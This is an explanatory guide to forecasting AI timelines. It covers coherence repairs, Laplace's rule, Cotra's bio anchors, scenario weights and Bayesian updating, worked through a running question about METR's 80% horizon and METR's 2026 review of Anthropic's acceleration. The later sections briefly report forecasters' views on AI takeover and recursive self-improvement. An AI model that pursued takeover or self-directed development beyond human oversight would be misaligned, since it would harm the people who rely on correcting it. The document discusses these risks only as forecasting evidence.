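AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both versions of the question. That is better than quoting only 2047, as many summaries do, but a combined date can hide how little the researchers' answers agree, so anyone who uses the survey should give both medians.

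The format in which people state a probability can affect their answer as much as the question does. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Very small probabilities are unusually hard to express, so a forecaster need not expect errors that large for probabilities between 10% and 90%.

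### Remedies, and how well they work

The evidence that lists distort judgment is much stronger than the evidence for any cure. Still, the experiments suggest three habits that cost little.

A forecaster can estimate the same probability using two different lists of scenarios and compare the answers. In the example above, a list of two items gave 35% for "within a year" and a list of five gave 27.5%. Their average is about 31%, close to her real belief of 30%, because the equal shares on the two lists, 50% and 20%, lie on either side of that belief. If both shares were above it, or both below, the two answers could agree and still be wrong. Leaving some time between the lists makes her less likely to repeat her first answers from memory.

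Splitting the catch-all into named parts helps with the mistake people made about cars. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people judged a branch of the diagram to be more important when it was presented as two. A forecaster can use this effect to give neglected possibilities more attention, but the experiment on causes of death shows that she may then give them too much. It is safer to name the parts while thinking and then judge the catch-all again as a whole.

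A forecaster can also assign probabilities to broad groups of scenarios before dividing them. Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite usually add up to about 100%, while those they give to many separate parts add up to more. In their experiment on causes of death, the two broad categories added up to 90% and their six parts to 126%.

This doesn't remove the pull towards equal shares, which is 50% each when there are two groups. If a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance and asks only whether it will happen, moving a quarter of the way towards 50% would raise her answer to about 16%. The first division should therefore be near the middle of her forecast, where she already believes each side has a chance close to 50%. She can then divide each half in the same way.

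### The periods for the running question

The forecaster's original three answers put a wait of 25 months in the same category as a wait that never ends. They also don't separate a result in the spring of 2027 from one in the autumn, although the lower end of her interval is only five months. She therefore replaces them with five, still counting from 1 December 2026:

| Answer | When METR first publishes a qualifying 80% horizon |
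|---|---|
| Within 6 months | By 1 June 2027 |
| 6 to 12 months | After that date, but by 1 December 2027 |
| 12 to 24 months | After that date, but by 1 December 2028 |
| 24 to 60 months | After that date, but by 1 December 2031 |
| Later, never or no comparable figure | Not by 1 December 2031 |

The earlier resolution criteria still apply, except that the last one now uses 1 December 2031 and the fifth answer. The later periods are longer because her uncertainty grows over time. A three-month difference matters a great deal in the first six months but very little in the fourth year.

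Her 5-to-40-month interval overlaps each of the first four periods. METR's fastest trend reaches the threshold only days before the 12-month boundary, so it doesn't clearly support the second period over the third.

"No comparable figure" means that METR has stopped publishing 80% horizons measured in human working time, for instance because it gives only ratings such as "borderline above the bar". The last answer has to cover all of its possibilities together because outsiders may be unable to tell them apart. If METR published its last horizon in 2029, nobody could be sure whether later models would have passed the threshold.

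Equal shares would give each of the five answers 20%, which is far too much for the first six months, since she puts only about a 5% chance on a wait of less than five months. She can guard against this by starting with two groups, divided at 12 months, the boundary closest to her 15-month median. She first asks whether METR will publish a qualifying horizon by 1 December 2027, then divides the periods before and after that date.

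She can make a second list from the horizon levels METR might have measured by 1 December 2028. The probability of a horizon at least 16 times the starting value should equal the combined probability of the first three periods. If she gets 70% from the dates and 55% from the levels, at least one of the lists has distorted her judgment, and she should recheck her reasons before settling on a number.

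## Dividing the probability so that it sums to one

A forecaster whose probabilities for rival outcomes add up to more than 100% will lose money if she bets at them, as with the three 40-cent tickets that together paid a dollar. Suppose exactly one of outcomes A, B, C and D must happen, and she pays 30, 50, 40 and 20 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if their outcome happens. She spends $1.40 and gets back $1. The seller makes 40 cents whichever outcome happens, without needing to know anything about the subject.

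### What the certain loss proves

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to an essay by Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Philosophers have since debated what he meant to prove and whether any version of the argument succeeds.

The forecaster's prices contradict each other even if she never bets and so loses nothing. One of the four outcomes must happen, so the four tickets together are worth exactly a dollar. She would presumably agree if asked, yet her separate prices add up to $1.40.

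Hajek points out that the standard argument assumes she would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Suppose instead that she would buy the four tickets at 15, 30, 25 and 10 cents but sell them only at 25, 45, 35 and 20. Buying all four costs 80 cents and selling all four brings in $1.25, so nobody can guarantee her a loss. She can therefore publish a range for each outcome without contradicting herself. If she publishes a single number for each, the numbers have to add up to 100%.

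### Repairing a sum that is too large

She can bring the total down to 100 by dividing every number by 1.4, or by subtracting 10 from each.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| Proportional scaling | 21 | 36 | 29 | 14 | 100 |
| Equal subtraction | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that both repairs find the nearest coherent probabilities, but under different measures of distance. Equal subtraction minimises the sum of the squared changes. Proportional scaling minimises the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between the old and new numbers.

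The choice of method can make a large difference when the probabilities add up to much more or less than 100%. One of Pettigrew's imaginary flu experts gives a 50% chance that there will be a pandemic in a certain year and a 10% chance that there won't. Adding 20 percentage points to each number raises the chance of a pandemic to 70%, while scaling both up in proportion raises it to 83%.

A small calculation shows that repairs can improve accuracy. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

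| Outcome that happens | Original numbers | Proportional scaling | Equal subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.10 |

Equal subtraction reduces the error by 0.04 whatever happens. Proportional scaling reduces it by more if A or D happens, but slightly increases it if B does. If error were measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, proportional scaling would be guaranteed to reduce it. These results support making some repair, but which repair is better depends on how one measures error.

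The right repair also depends on the kind of mistake she made. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* explains that the least-squares repair gives the most likely coherent numbers if random errors of the same typical size affected every answer. If larger numbers tend to have larger errors, they should change more, as they do under scaling. Equal subtraction can also make small probabilities negative. Taking 10 points from an outcome at 5% would leave −5%, so she would have to set it to zero and take the rest from the others. Scaling is safer for a list that includes unlikely outcomes.

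*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) applies the closest coherent beliefs to any set of events, including events that overlap. If she gives the same event 70% in her list of dates and 55% in her list of levels, the least-squares repair changes both to 62.5%. No formula can identify which list was wrong. If she remembers that she inflated one item by thinking about it in several parts, she should correct that item instead of spreading the correction over all of them.

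Researchers have also tested such methods on real forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) gave more weight to people whose answers were more coherent, which made group forecasts about sports and the economy more accurate. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) used each person's answers to several related questions both to adjust those answers and to set that person's weight. Other researchers have found that such methods improved forecasts of American presidential elections.

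Much of this evidence concerns groups of forecasters. Someone who often contradicts herself may know less about the subject, so a group can improve its forecast by giving hers less weight. A single forecaster who corrects her own probabilities doesn't get that benefit and should expect a smaller improvement.

She can also avoid the problem by judging ratios. She might decide that A is one and a half times as likely as D, B two and a half times and C twice. The ratio A : B : C : D is then 3 : 5 : 4 : 2, which gives probabilities of 21%, 36%, 29% and 14%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that earlier research found advantages in deriving probabilities from relative judgments like these.

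### Equal shares

A forecaster with no reason to think one outcome more likely than another can give every outcome the same probability. She needs no data to do this, and nobody can accuse her of favouring an outcome.

But the probabilities that equal shares give depend on how she wrote the list. With her original three answers to the running question, equal shares give a 33% chance that METR will publish a qualifying horizon within a year. The five periods that replaced those answers include two within that year, so the chance becomes 40%. Equal shares suit a die because its faces are alike, but these periods range from six months to all the time after 2031.

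### A yearly chance from past failures

If people have tried something every year and never succeeded, the length of that record says something about next year. Laplace's rule turns the record into a probability. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that all values of that chance were equally likely before the first attempt. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* applies the rule to about 60 years of unsuccessful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which gives a 1 in 62 chance (1.6%) of success in the next year. After n unsuccessful years, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1), or 14% for the next ten years.

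*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) finds severe problems with using the rule in this way. It defines AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success when there are no attempts on record, so a forecaster using it in the first year of AI research would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 12 months.

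Davidson replaced the rule with a family of rules that have four inputs:

- the probability of success on the first trial;
- the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting probability;
- the date from which failures count;
- the definition of a trial, such as one calendar year.

If f is the probability of success on the first trial, v the number of virtual successes and n the number of failures so far, the chance of success on the next trial is v ÷ (v/f + n). Laplace's rule sets f to one half and v to 1. If f is 1%, 60 failures lower the chance to 0.6% with one virtual success, but only to 0.94% with ten. In his *Report on semi-informative priors*, Davidson estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

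A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's framework, called the method useless because AI research had no clear first trial whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson used common sense and the history of other technologies to choose his inputs, which limits how arbitrary they can be. But he also wrote in his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that he sometimes constrained the inputs using his judgment of what final answer was reasonable. To that extent, the formula makes his judgments consistent but adds no evidence for them.

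The method is most useful for events that give no sign of approaching. It suits the running question poorly because the record starts empty on 1 December 2026. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. With half-yearly trials, it gives 67% for the same year, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The rule also ignores partial progress. If METR's highest 80% horizon had reached 15 times the starting value after three years, the rule would count three failures and lower the chance for the fourth year.

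### A chain of conditional questions

A forecaster can also go through the periods in order and ask, each time, how likely the event is if it has not happened yet. Suppose she gives these answers:

| Question | Her answer | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Will METR publish a qualifying horizon within 6 months? | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| If not, will it do so by 12 months? | 26% | 25% |
| If not, by 24 months? | 53% | 38% |
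| If not, by 60 months? | 59% | 20% |
| None of these | | 14% |

To get the share for 6 to 12 months, she multiplies 26% by the 97.5% left after the first answer. Each later answer divides only what remains, so the shares add up to 100% apart from rounding. Answering the questions also makes her consider what a long wait would mean. If METR had published no qualifying horizon by December 2028, she would probably conclude that progress had slowed, and would not simply expect another 14-month wait.

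That is hard to do well, because she has to imagine knowing things in 2028 that she doesn't know now. Mistakes also carry forward. If she gives the first six months 10% instead of 2.5%, the share for every later period shrinks, even though she hasn't changed her mind about those periods.

Chains of causes are riskier than chains of dates. She might say that a model has an 80% chance of being good enough by December 2028, that METR then has a 90% chance of having long enough tasks, and that the developer then has a 92% chance of letting METR test the model in time. The product is 66%. If she set each of the three probabilities five points too low, the product would fall to 55%. She must also estimate each probability assuming that the earlier conditions have been met. For example, METR might put more effort into longer tasks once models needed them, so its chance of having them given such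 a model could be higher than its overall chance.

### Weights on rival models

When experts disagree about how the future will unfold, a forecaster can calculate the probabilities under each view and average them, giving more weight to the views she finds more plausible. This keeps some probability on outcomes that her favourite view rules out but others allow.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines is a well-known example. She wanted to know when developers would be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so she used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

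| Anchor for the computing required | Weight |
|---|---|
| A human brain's activity over one childhood | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds | 20% |
| The same, with tasks of intermediate length | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting up to years | 15% |
| A network with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
| All the brain activity in the evolution that led to humans | 10% |
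| None of these | 10% |

She then forecast how quickly available computing power and training efficiency would grow, which turned each anchor into a range of dates. Her median was about 2050.

The anchors gave very different estimates of how much computing AI would need, but they all used the same growth forecasts. The Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that these shared forecasts caused most of the error. Cotra had expected better training methods to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. The essay estimates that efficiency actually improved by 200% a year. Including growth in computing power, it puts the expected rate of improvement at 3.6-fold a year and the actual rate at 10.7-fold.

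The essay puts the required growth at a factor of about a trillion, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, Cotra would have needed an anchor about 300,000 times smaller to shorten the forecast by ten years. Her 10% for "none of these" did not cover the error, because it allowed for an anchor she had missed and the mistake was in the growth rate.

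Critics had seen parts of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He thought the important one was the growth of computing power, but mentioned in passing that the evidence on training efficiency was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the model was overconfident because it treated important quantities as single values instead of ranges.

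The essay's reply is that the method works well once the growth rates are right. John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, by Davidson, and got AGI in 2030. The odd anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. By the essay's own account, this may have been luck. Its case is also incomplete because nobody has built AGI yet, so the 2030 date can only be compared with what people now expect. Cotra's error about the date therefore remains a matter of opinion, although her error about growth is well documented.

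In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

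Because these chances are cumulative, a reader has to subtract them to get the share for each period: 15% by 2030, 20% from 2031 to 2036, 25% from 2037 to 2050, and 40% later or never. Subtraction can also reveal oddities, as it did when readers noticed that Cotra had given about 10% by 2026. That left only 5% for 2027 to 2030, which made each of those years less likely than the years just before them. Her numbers were coherent, but she had given no obvious reason for the dip.

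Cotra faced rival trends again in January 2026, when she forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of the year. She explains that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, the record of about five hours would have grown to about 46 hours. Her single adjustment gave the faster trend little influence, and writing down a weight for each trend would have made that choice easier to see and question.

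### The running question's probability table

For the running question, the forecaster defines four scenarios for how fast models will improve on tasks like METR's over the next two years, so that every possible future belongs to exactly one. In the "halted" scenario, models stop improving, or companies stop offering better ones, for at least a year. Otherwise, an average doubling time of less than three months is "faster", three to five months is "unchanged", and more than five months is "slower".

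She gives "unchanged" the largest weight, 40%, because the record of earlier forecasts supports relying on the recent trend.

Her 25% for "faster" reflects METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Zvi, METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the evidence hidden from outsiders had several plausible interpretations.

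She also gives 25% to "slower", partly because of Naam's evidence that horizons on real research work are growing more slowly than METR's trend. The remaining 10% goes to "halted".

Next she asks how likely each period is under each scenario:

| Scenario | Weight | Within 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 60 months | Later, never or no comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
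| Faster | 25% | 10% | 55% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Slower | 25% | 0% | 5% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Halted | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **2.5%** | **25%** | **38.25%** | **20.25%** | **14%** |

The "faster" row includes some late dates because METR might not have long enough tasks when the models are ready, or might stop publishing horizons. The "slower" row has a 5% chance of an early date because a lucky test result could put one model over the threshold.

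To get the total for 12 to 24 months, she multiplies each scenario's weight by its chance for that period and adds the results:

- faster: 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625
- unchanged: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24
- slower: 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075
- halted: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

The sum is 0.3825, or 38.25%. The five totals add up to 100% because the weights add up to 100%, and so does each row. If she rounds the totals for publication, they become 3%, 25%, 38%, 20% and 14%, which still add up to 100%.

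The table gives a 27.5% chance within one year and about 66% within two. Her interval of 5 to 40 months, with 10% on "never", implies roughly 33% and 70%. The table's figures are a little lower because she put 35% on "slower" and "halted" together and only 25% on "faster". The gap of about five points is small compared with the effect of choosing different weights.

### Which numbers matter most

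She can test the weights by moving ten points from "unchanged" to each of the other scenarios:

| Change | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Not within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 27.5% | 66% | 14% |
| Ten points to "faster" | 31.5% | 66% | 14% |
| Ten points to "slower" | 25.5% | 61% | 15% |
| Ten points to "halted" | 25% | 58% | 20.5% |

The weight on "faster" matters most to a firm planning next year's work. It hardly affects the two-year figure, since an unchanged trend would probably reach the threshold by then too. The weight on "halted" matters more to a regulator drafting a five-year law.

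Larger disagreements about the weights change the forecast more. Someone who finds Naam's evidence convincing might give the four scenarios 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, in the table's order, for a 16% chance within a year. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might choose 50%, 35%, 10% and 5%, for a 42% chance. Within two years, the chances would be about 50% and 79%. The two could then argue about the weights, which is more productive than arguing about whether progress will be "fast".

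Changing the chances within a row can affect the overall forecast more than changing the weights. An unchanged trend would reach the threshold in mid-February 2028, about eleven weeks after the one-year boundary. If the forecaster moved 20 points in the row for that trend from the second year to the second half of the first year, the overall chance within a year would rise by 8 points, twice as much as if the forecaster gave "faster" another ten points of weight.

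Changing the weights cannot correct a mistake that all four rows share. Cotra's anchors, for example, shared a growth rate, so reweighting them could not correct an error in it. Here every row depends on METR's ability to measure horizons of 64 hours or more soon after models reach them. If the rows omitted a 20% chance, independent of the pace of progress, that METR could not publish such a measurement before December 2027, including it would lower the chance within a year from 27.5% to 22%.

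### Reserving probability for what nobody has thought of

Her list of periods leaves nothing out, so even a complete surprise will produce one of the five answers. The surprise could still make all four rows wrong. She can allow for this by adding a fifth scenario, "something else", and spreading its probability widely. If she spreads it equally over the five periods and reduces the other weights in proportion, the totals become:

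| Weight on "something else" | Within 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 60 months | Later, never or no comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 25% | 38% | 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 36% | 20% | 14.6% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 23.5% | 33% | 20% | 15.8% |

The reserve barely affects the likely periods but greatly affects the least likely one. The same would be true of any small probability, such as the chance of a disaster that none of a forecaster's scenarios includes.

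She can use her own record to estimate how large the reserve should be. Suppose she has made 20 earlier lists of scenarios, and in two cases something she had never considered decided the outcome. Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or about 14%, for the next list. With only ten earlier lists and no surprises, it would still give 1 in 12, or about 8%. The rule works better here than it did for AGI because she has made many similar lists. But if most of them concerned AI in the same few years, they count as fewer than 20 independent cases.

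A reserve of about 10% is therefore reasonable, and Cotra also left that share unassigned to any of her anchors. Thirty percent looks too high for this question. It would give the first six months almost an 8% chance, although reaching the threshold by then would require a doubling every six weeks. It would also pull the forecast towards equal shares for each period, which depend on how the periods happen to be divided.

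The reserve also explains why her table gives early dates less probability than her earlier interval did. The interval gave a 5% chance of a wait of less than five months if METR ever publishes a qualifying horizon, or 4.5% after allowing for "never". She based it on the errors in past forecasts, which already include surprises. The table's four rows cover only the futures she thought of, and they give the first six months 2.5%. For simplicity she leaves "something else" out of the running table, so its figure for those months is probably a little low. A firm with a lot to lose from an early result should plan on a 4% or 5% chance.

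## Revising the probabilities when evidence arrives

Suppose on 1 June 2027, six months into the running question, METR's highest 80% horizon is only about twice the starting value. At the recent pace, it would have grown by a factor of 3.2. The forecaster had assigned 25% to "faster", 40% to "unchanged", 25% to "slower" and 10% to "halted", and she now has to decide how much to change these probabilities.

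Bayes' rule tells her how. For each scenario she estimates a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if that scenario is true. She multiplies each weight by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to one:

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of all such products)

| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood of one doubling | Product | New weight |
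|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.38 |
| Slower | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.48 |
| Halted | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.315** | **1.00** |

The likelihoods are her own judgments. She gives "faster" 0.10 rather than zero because METR might be late in measuring the best model. The likelihoods don't have to add up to one, since each is the chance of the same result in a different scenario. Changing them can change which scenario leads. If she had given "unchanged" a likelihood of 0.45 instead of 0.30, it would have stayed ahead of "slower", by 48% to 40%.

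She needs to revise her old table as well as the weights, because she filled it in before she knew that three doublings would still be missing in June. Reaching a qualifying horizon by 1 December 2027 would now take one doubling every two months. If she gives that a 30% chance under "faster", 5% under "unchanged" and 1% under "slower", her total with the new weights is about 5%. If she had kept the old table and only dropped its first six months, the total would have been 17%. Revising both doesn't count the evidence twice, because the weights describe which scenario she is probably in and the table describes what can still happen in each one.

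### Evidence that should not move her

Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result. Here they are 1 : 3 : 6 : 2, and halving all four numbers would give the same new weights. This makes the rule much easier to use. An exact result, such as a horizon of 8 hours 12 minutes, might have less than a 1% chance in every scenario, but she only needs to judge how likely it is in one scenario relative to another. If it is twice as likely under "slower" as under "unchanged", the odds between them change from 25 : 40 to 50 : 40. An impressive product launch would not change her weights if companies would stage one in all four scenarios.

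She also learns nothing new from a second report of the same fact. METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) are largely the same article, while Infobae and The Indian Express wrote their own summaries. If she thinks the findings are twice as likely under "faster" as under "unchanged", she should double the odds of "faster" against "unchanged". If she counted the four articles separately, she would multiply those odds by 16.

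Updating on other people's forecasts can also count the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project called METR's report the biggest single influence on its new dates, so someone who updates on the report and then on those dates is mostly counting the report twice.

### Why she cannot expect to move in a known direction

On 1 December the forecaster could have written down likelihoods for every result she might see in June:

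| Growth in six months | Faster | Unchanged | Slower | Halted | Overall chance | New weight on "slower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 5% | 10% | 25% | 70% | 18.5% | 34% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 times | 10% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 31.5% | 48% |
| More than 2.5 times | 85% | 60% | 15% | 10% | 50% | 7.5% |

The average of the last column, weighted by each row's overall chance, is 25%, the same as the current weight on "slower". The two always match, because if she expected the June figures to raise that weight on average, she would have a reason to raise it in December.

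A forecaster can still expect her probability to move slightly in one direction, as long as a small chance of a large move in the other direction balances it. For example, when a forecast has a deadline, each month without a qualifying horizon slightly lowers the probability of one before the deadline, but the arrival of one would raise it to 100%.

Without such an explanation, a forecaster who finds a long run of moves in the same direction in her own record is probably moving too little each time, as Todd did when he kept forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one. If moves up and down are equally likely, all eight moves should go the same way in about one of every 128 series of eight moves.

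A forecaster can also revise her probability too much. If she is calibrated and starts at probability p, the squares of all her changes until the answer is known add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). From 27.5%, that is about 0.20. Ten swings of 20 points would add up to 0.40. One question can exceed the average by luck, but a forecaster who swings this much on most questions is reacting to noise.

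### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any change came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw: test scores and training data for internal models, computing budgets, records of who had contributed to which advances, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

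The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, a version of the one Epoch AI publishes. On this index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and that nearly every version gave a speed-up of about two. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) The index therefore agrees with METR's overall estimate, which is about two with a range of 1.3 to 3.

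METR looked for the cause mostly by elimination. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, and it also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains that these might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. The timing fitted AI, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. METR's guess of about 80% for AI's share applies only to October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. An argument by elimination is weaker than a measurement, and readers can't check most of the steps in this one.

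Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Both figures could still be true. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

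The twofold speed-up may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae adds that it could be too low for future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR had little confidence in its finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop progress within 12 months, because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

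Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the company's redactions to the report, originally about 100 pages long, made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

On the same day, METR published a review saying that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had set itself a safety threshold of two years of progress in one year, and in August it estimated that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

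### Who changed their minds

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research (a "superhuman AI researcher") from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi reports that all the project's forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Paul Christiano now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and has called for a pause.

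Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, said he had been seriously wrong. He said the report had greatly raised his probability of superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast much less. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He objects that the others could have foreseen the evidence, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. In the system cards it publishes with its models, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. He argues that anyone who made a large change in November was correcting an earlier mistake.

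Bayes' rule makes part of this objection exact. A likelihood can't exceed 100%, so evidence can multiply a scenario's weight by at most 1 divided by the probability the forecaster had given that evidence. Someone who was 90% sure that METR would find a large speed-up could raise a 40% weight to about 44% at most. Daniel Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance, so some of his weights could rise as much as 25-fold. He and Mowshowitz could both be applying the rule correctly, having started with different probabilities.

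The surprise alone is weak evidence that Kokotajlo's starting point was unreasonable, because events to which calibrated forecasters give a 4% chance happen one time in 25. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. That was a fair reading then, but it was harder to defend by the autumn, since the Opus 5.5 estimate alone was already above Greenblatt's whole range. Mowshowitz is therefore largely right about the last few weeks before the report, though METR did add an outside check on the company's figures and results from newer internal models.

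### How large a change each reading supports

Toby Ord raised the strongest doubt about the size of the speed-up that Rodriguez found. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates from the same scores a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

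Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against its rivals' models, which could mean the company was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

These readings support quite different changes. Take Lifland's earlier median as mid-2030, and suppose for simplicity that it assumed progress at the old pace. About 3.65 years of such progress then remained in November 2026:

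| Reading of the evidence | When that progress is complete |
|---|---|
| Steady speed-up of 1.4 (Ord) | June 2029 |
| Steady speed-up of 2 (METR's central estimate) | September 2028 |
| Steady speed-up of 3 | January 2028 |
| Speed-up of 2 that itself doubles every six months | October 2027 |

Even a steady threefold speed-up doesn't bring the date into 2027. Lifland's earlier forecast surely assumed some acceleration already, which would mean more work remains and make 2027 harder to reach. He also used other evidence, and may have changed his mind about how much progress is needed. But the public evidence supports moving a median like his earlier by one to two years much better than by three. The larger move depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, and the main public evidence for that is that METR did not find a bottleneck.

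For the running question, the forecaster's 25% on "faster" dates from 1 December and already takes METR's report into account, so she can't raise it again for the same news. She can check how much the report contributed. Suppose she would have given "faster" one chance in seven on 4 November, and thinks METR's findings were twice as likely in that scenario as in each of the others, which gives 25%. Someone who accepts Ord's reading might use a ratio of only 1.25 and get 17%, while someone who trusts the redacted evidence might use 4 and get 40%. If the other scenarios' probabilities are scaled in proportion, the chance of a qualifying horizon within a year is 24% in the first case and 35% in the second, compared with her 27.5%.

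Naam would revise his probabilities less than any of the others, because his figures from real research work show a much slower rise in reliability. His evidence and METR's are compatible if Anthropic's gains are mostly on tasks that a program can check.

### Dates that had moved later

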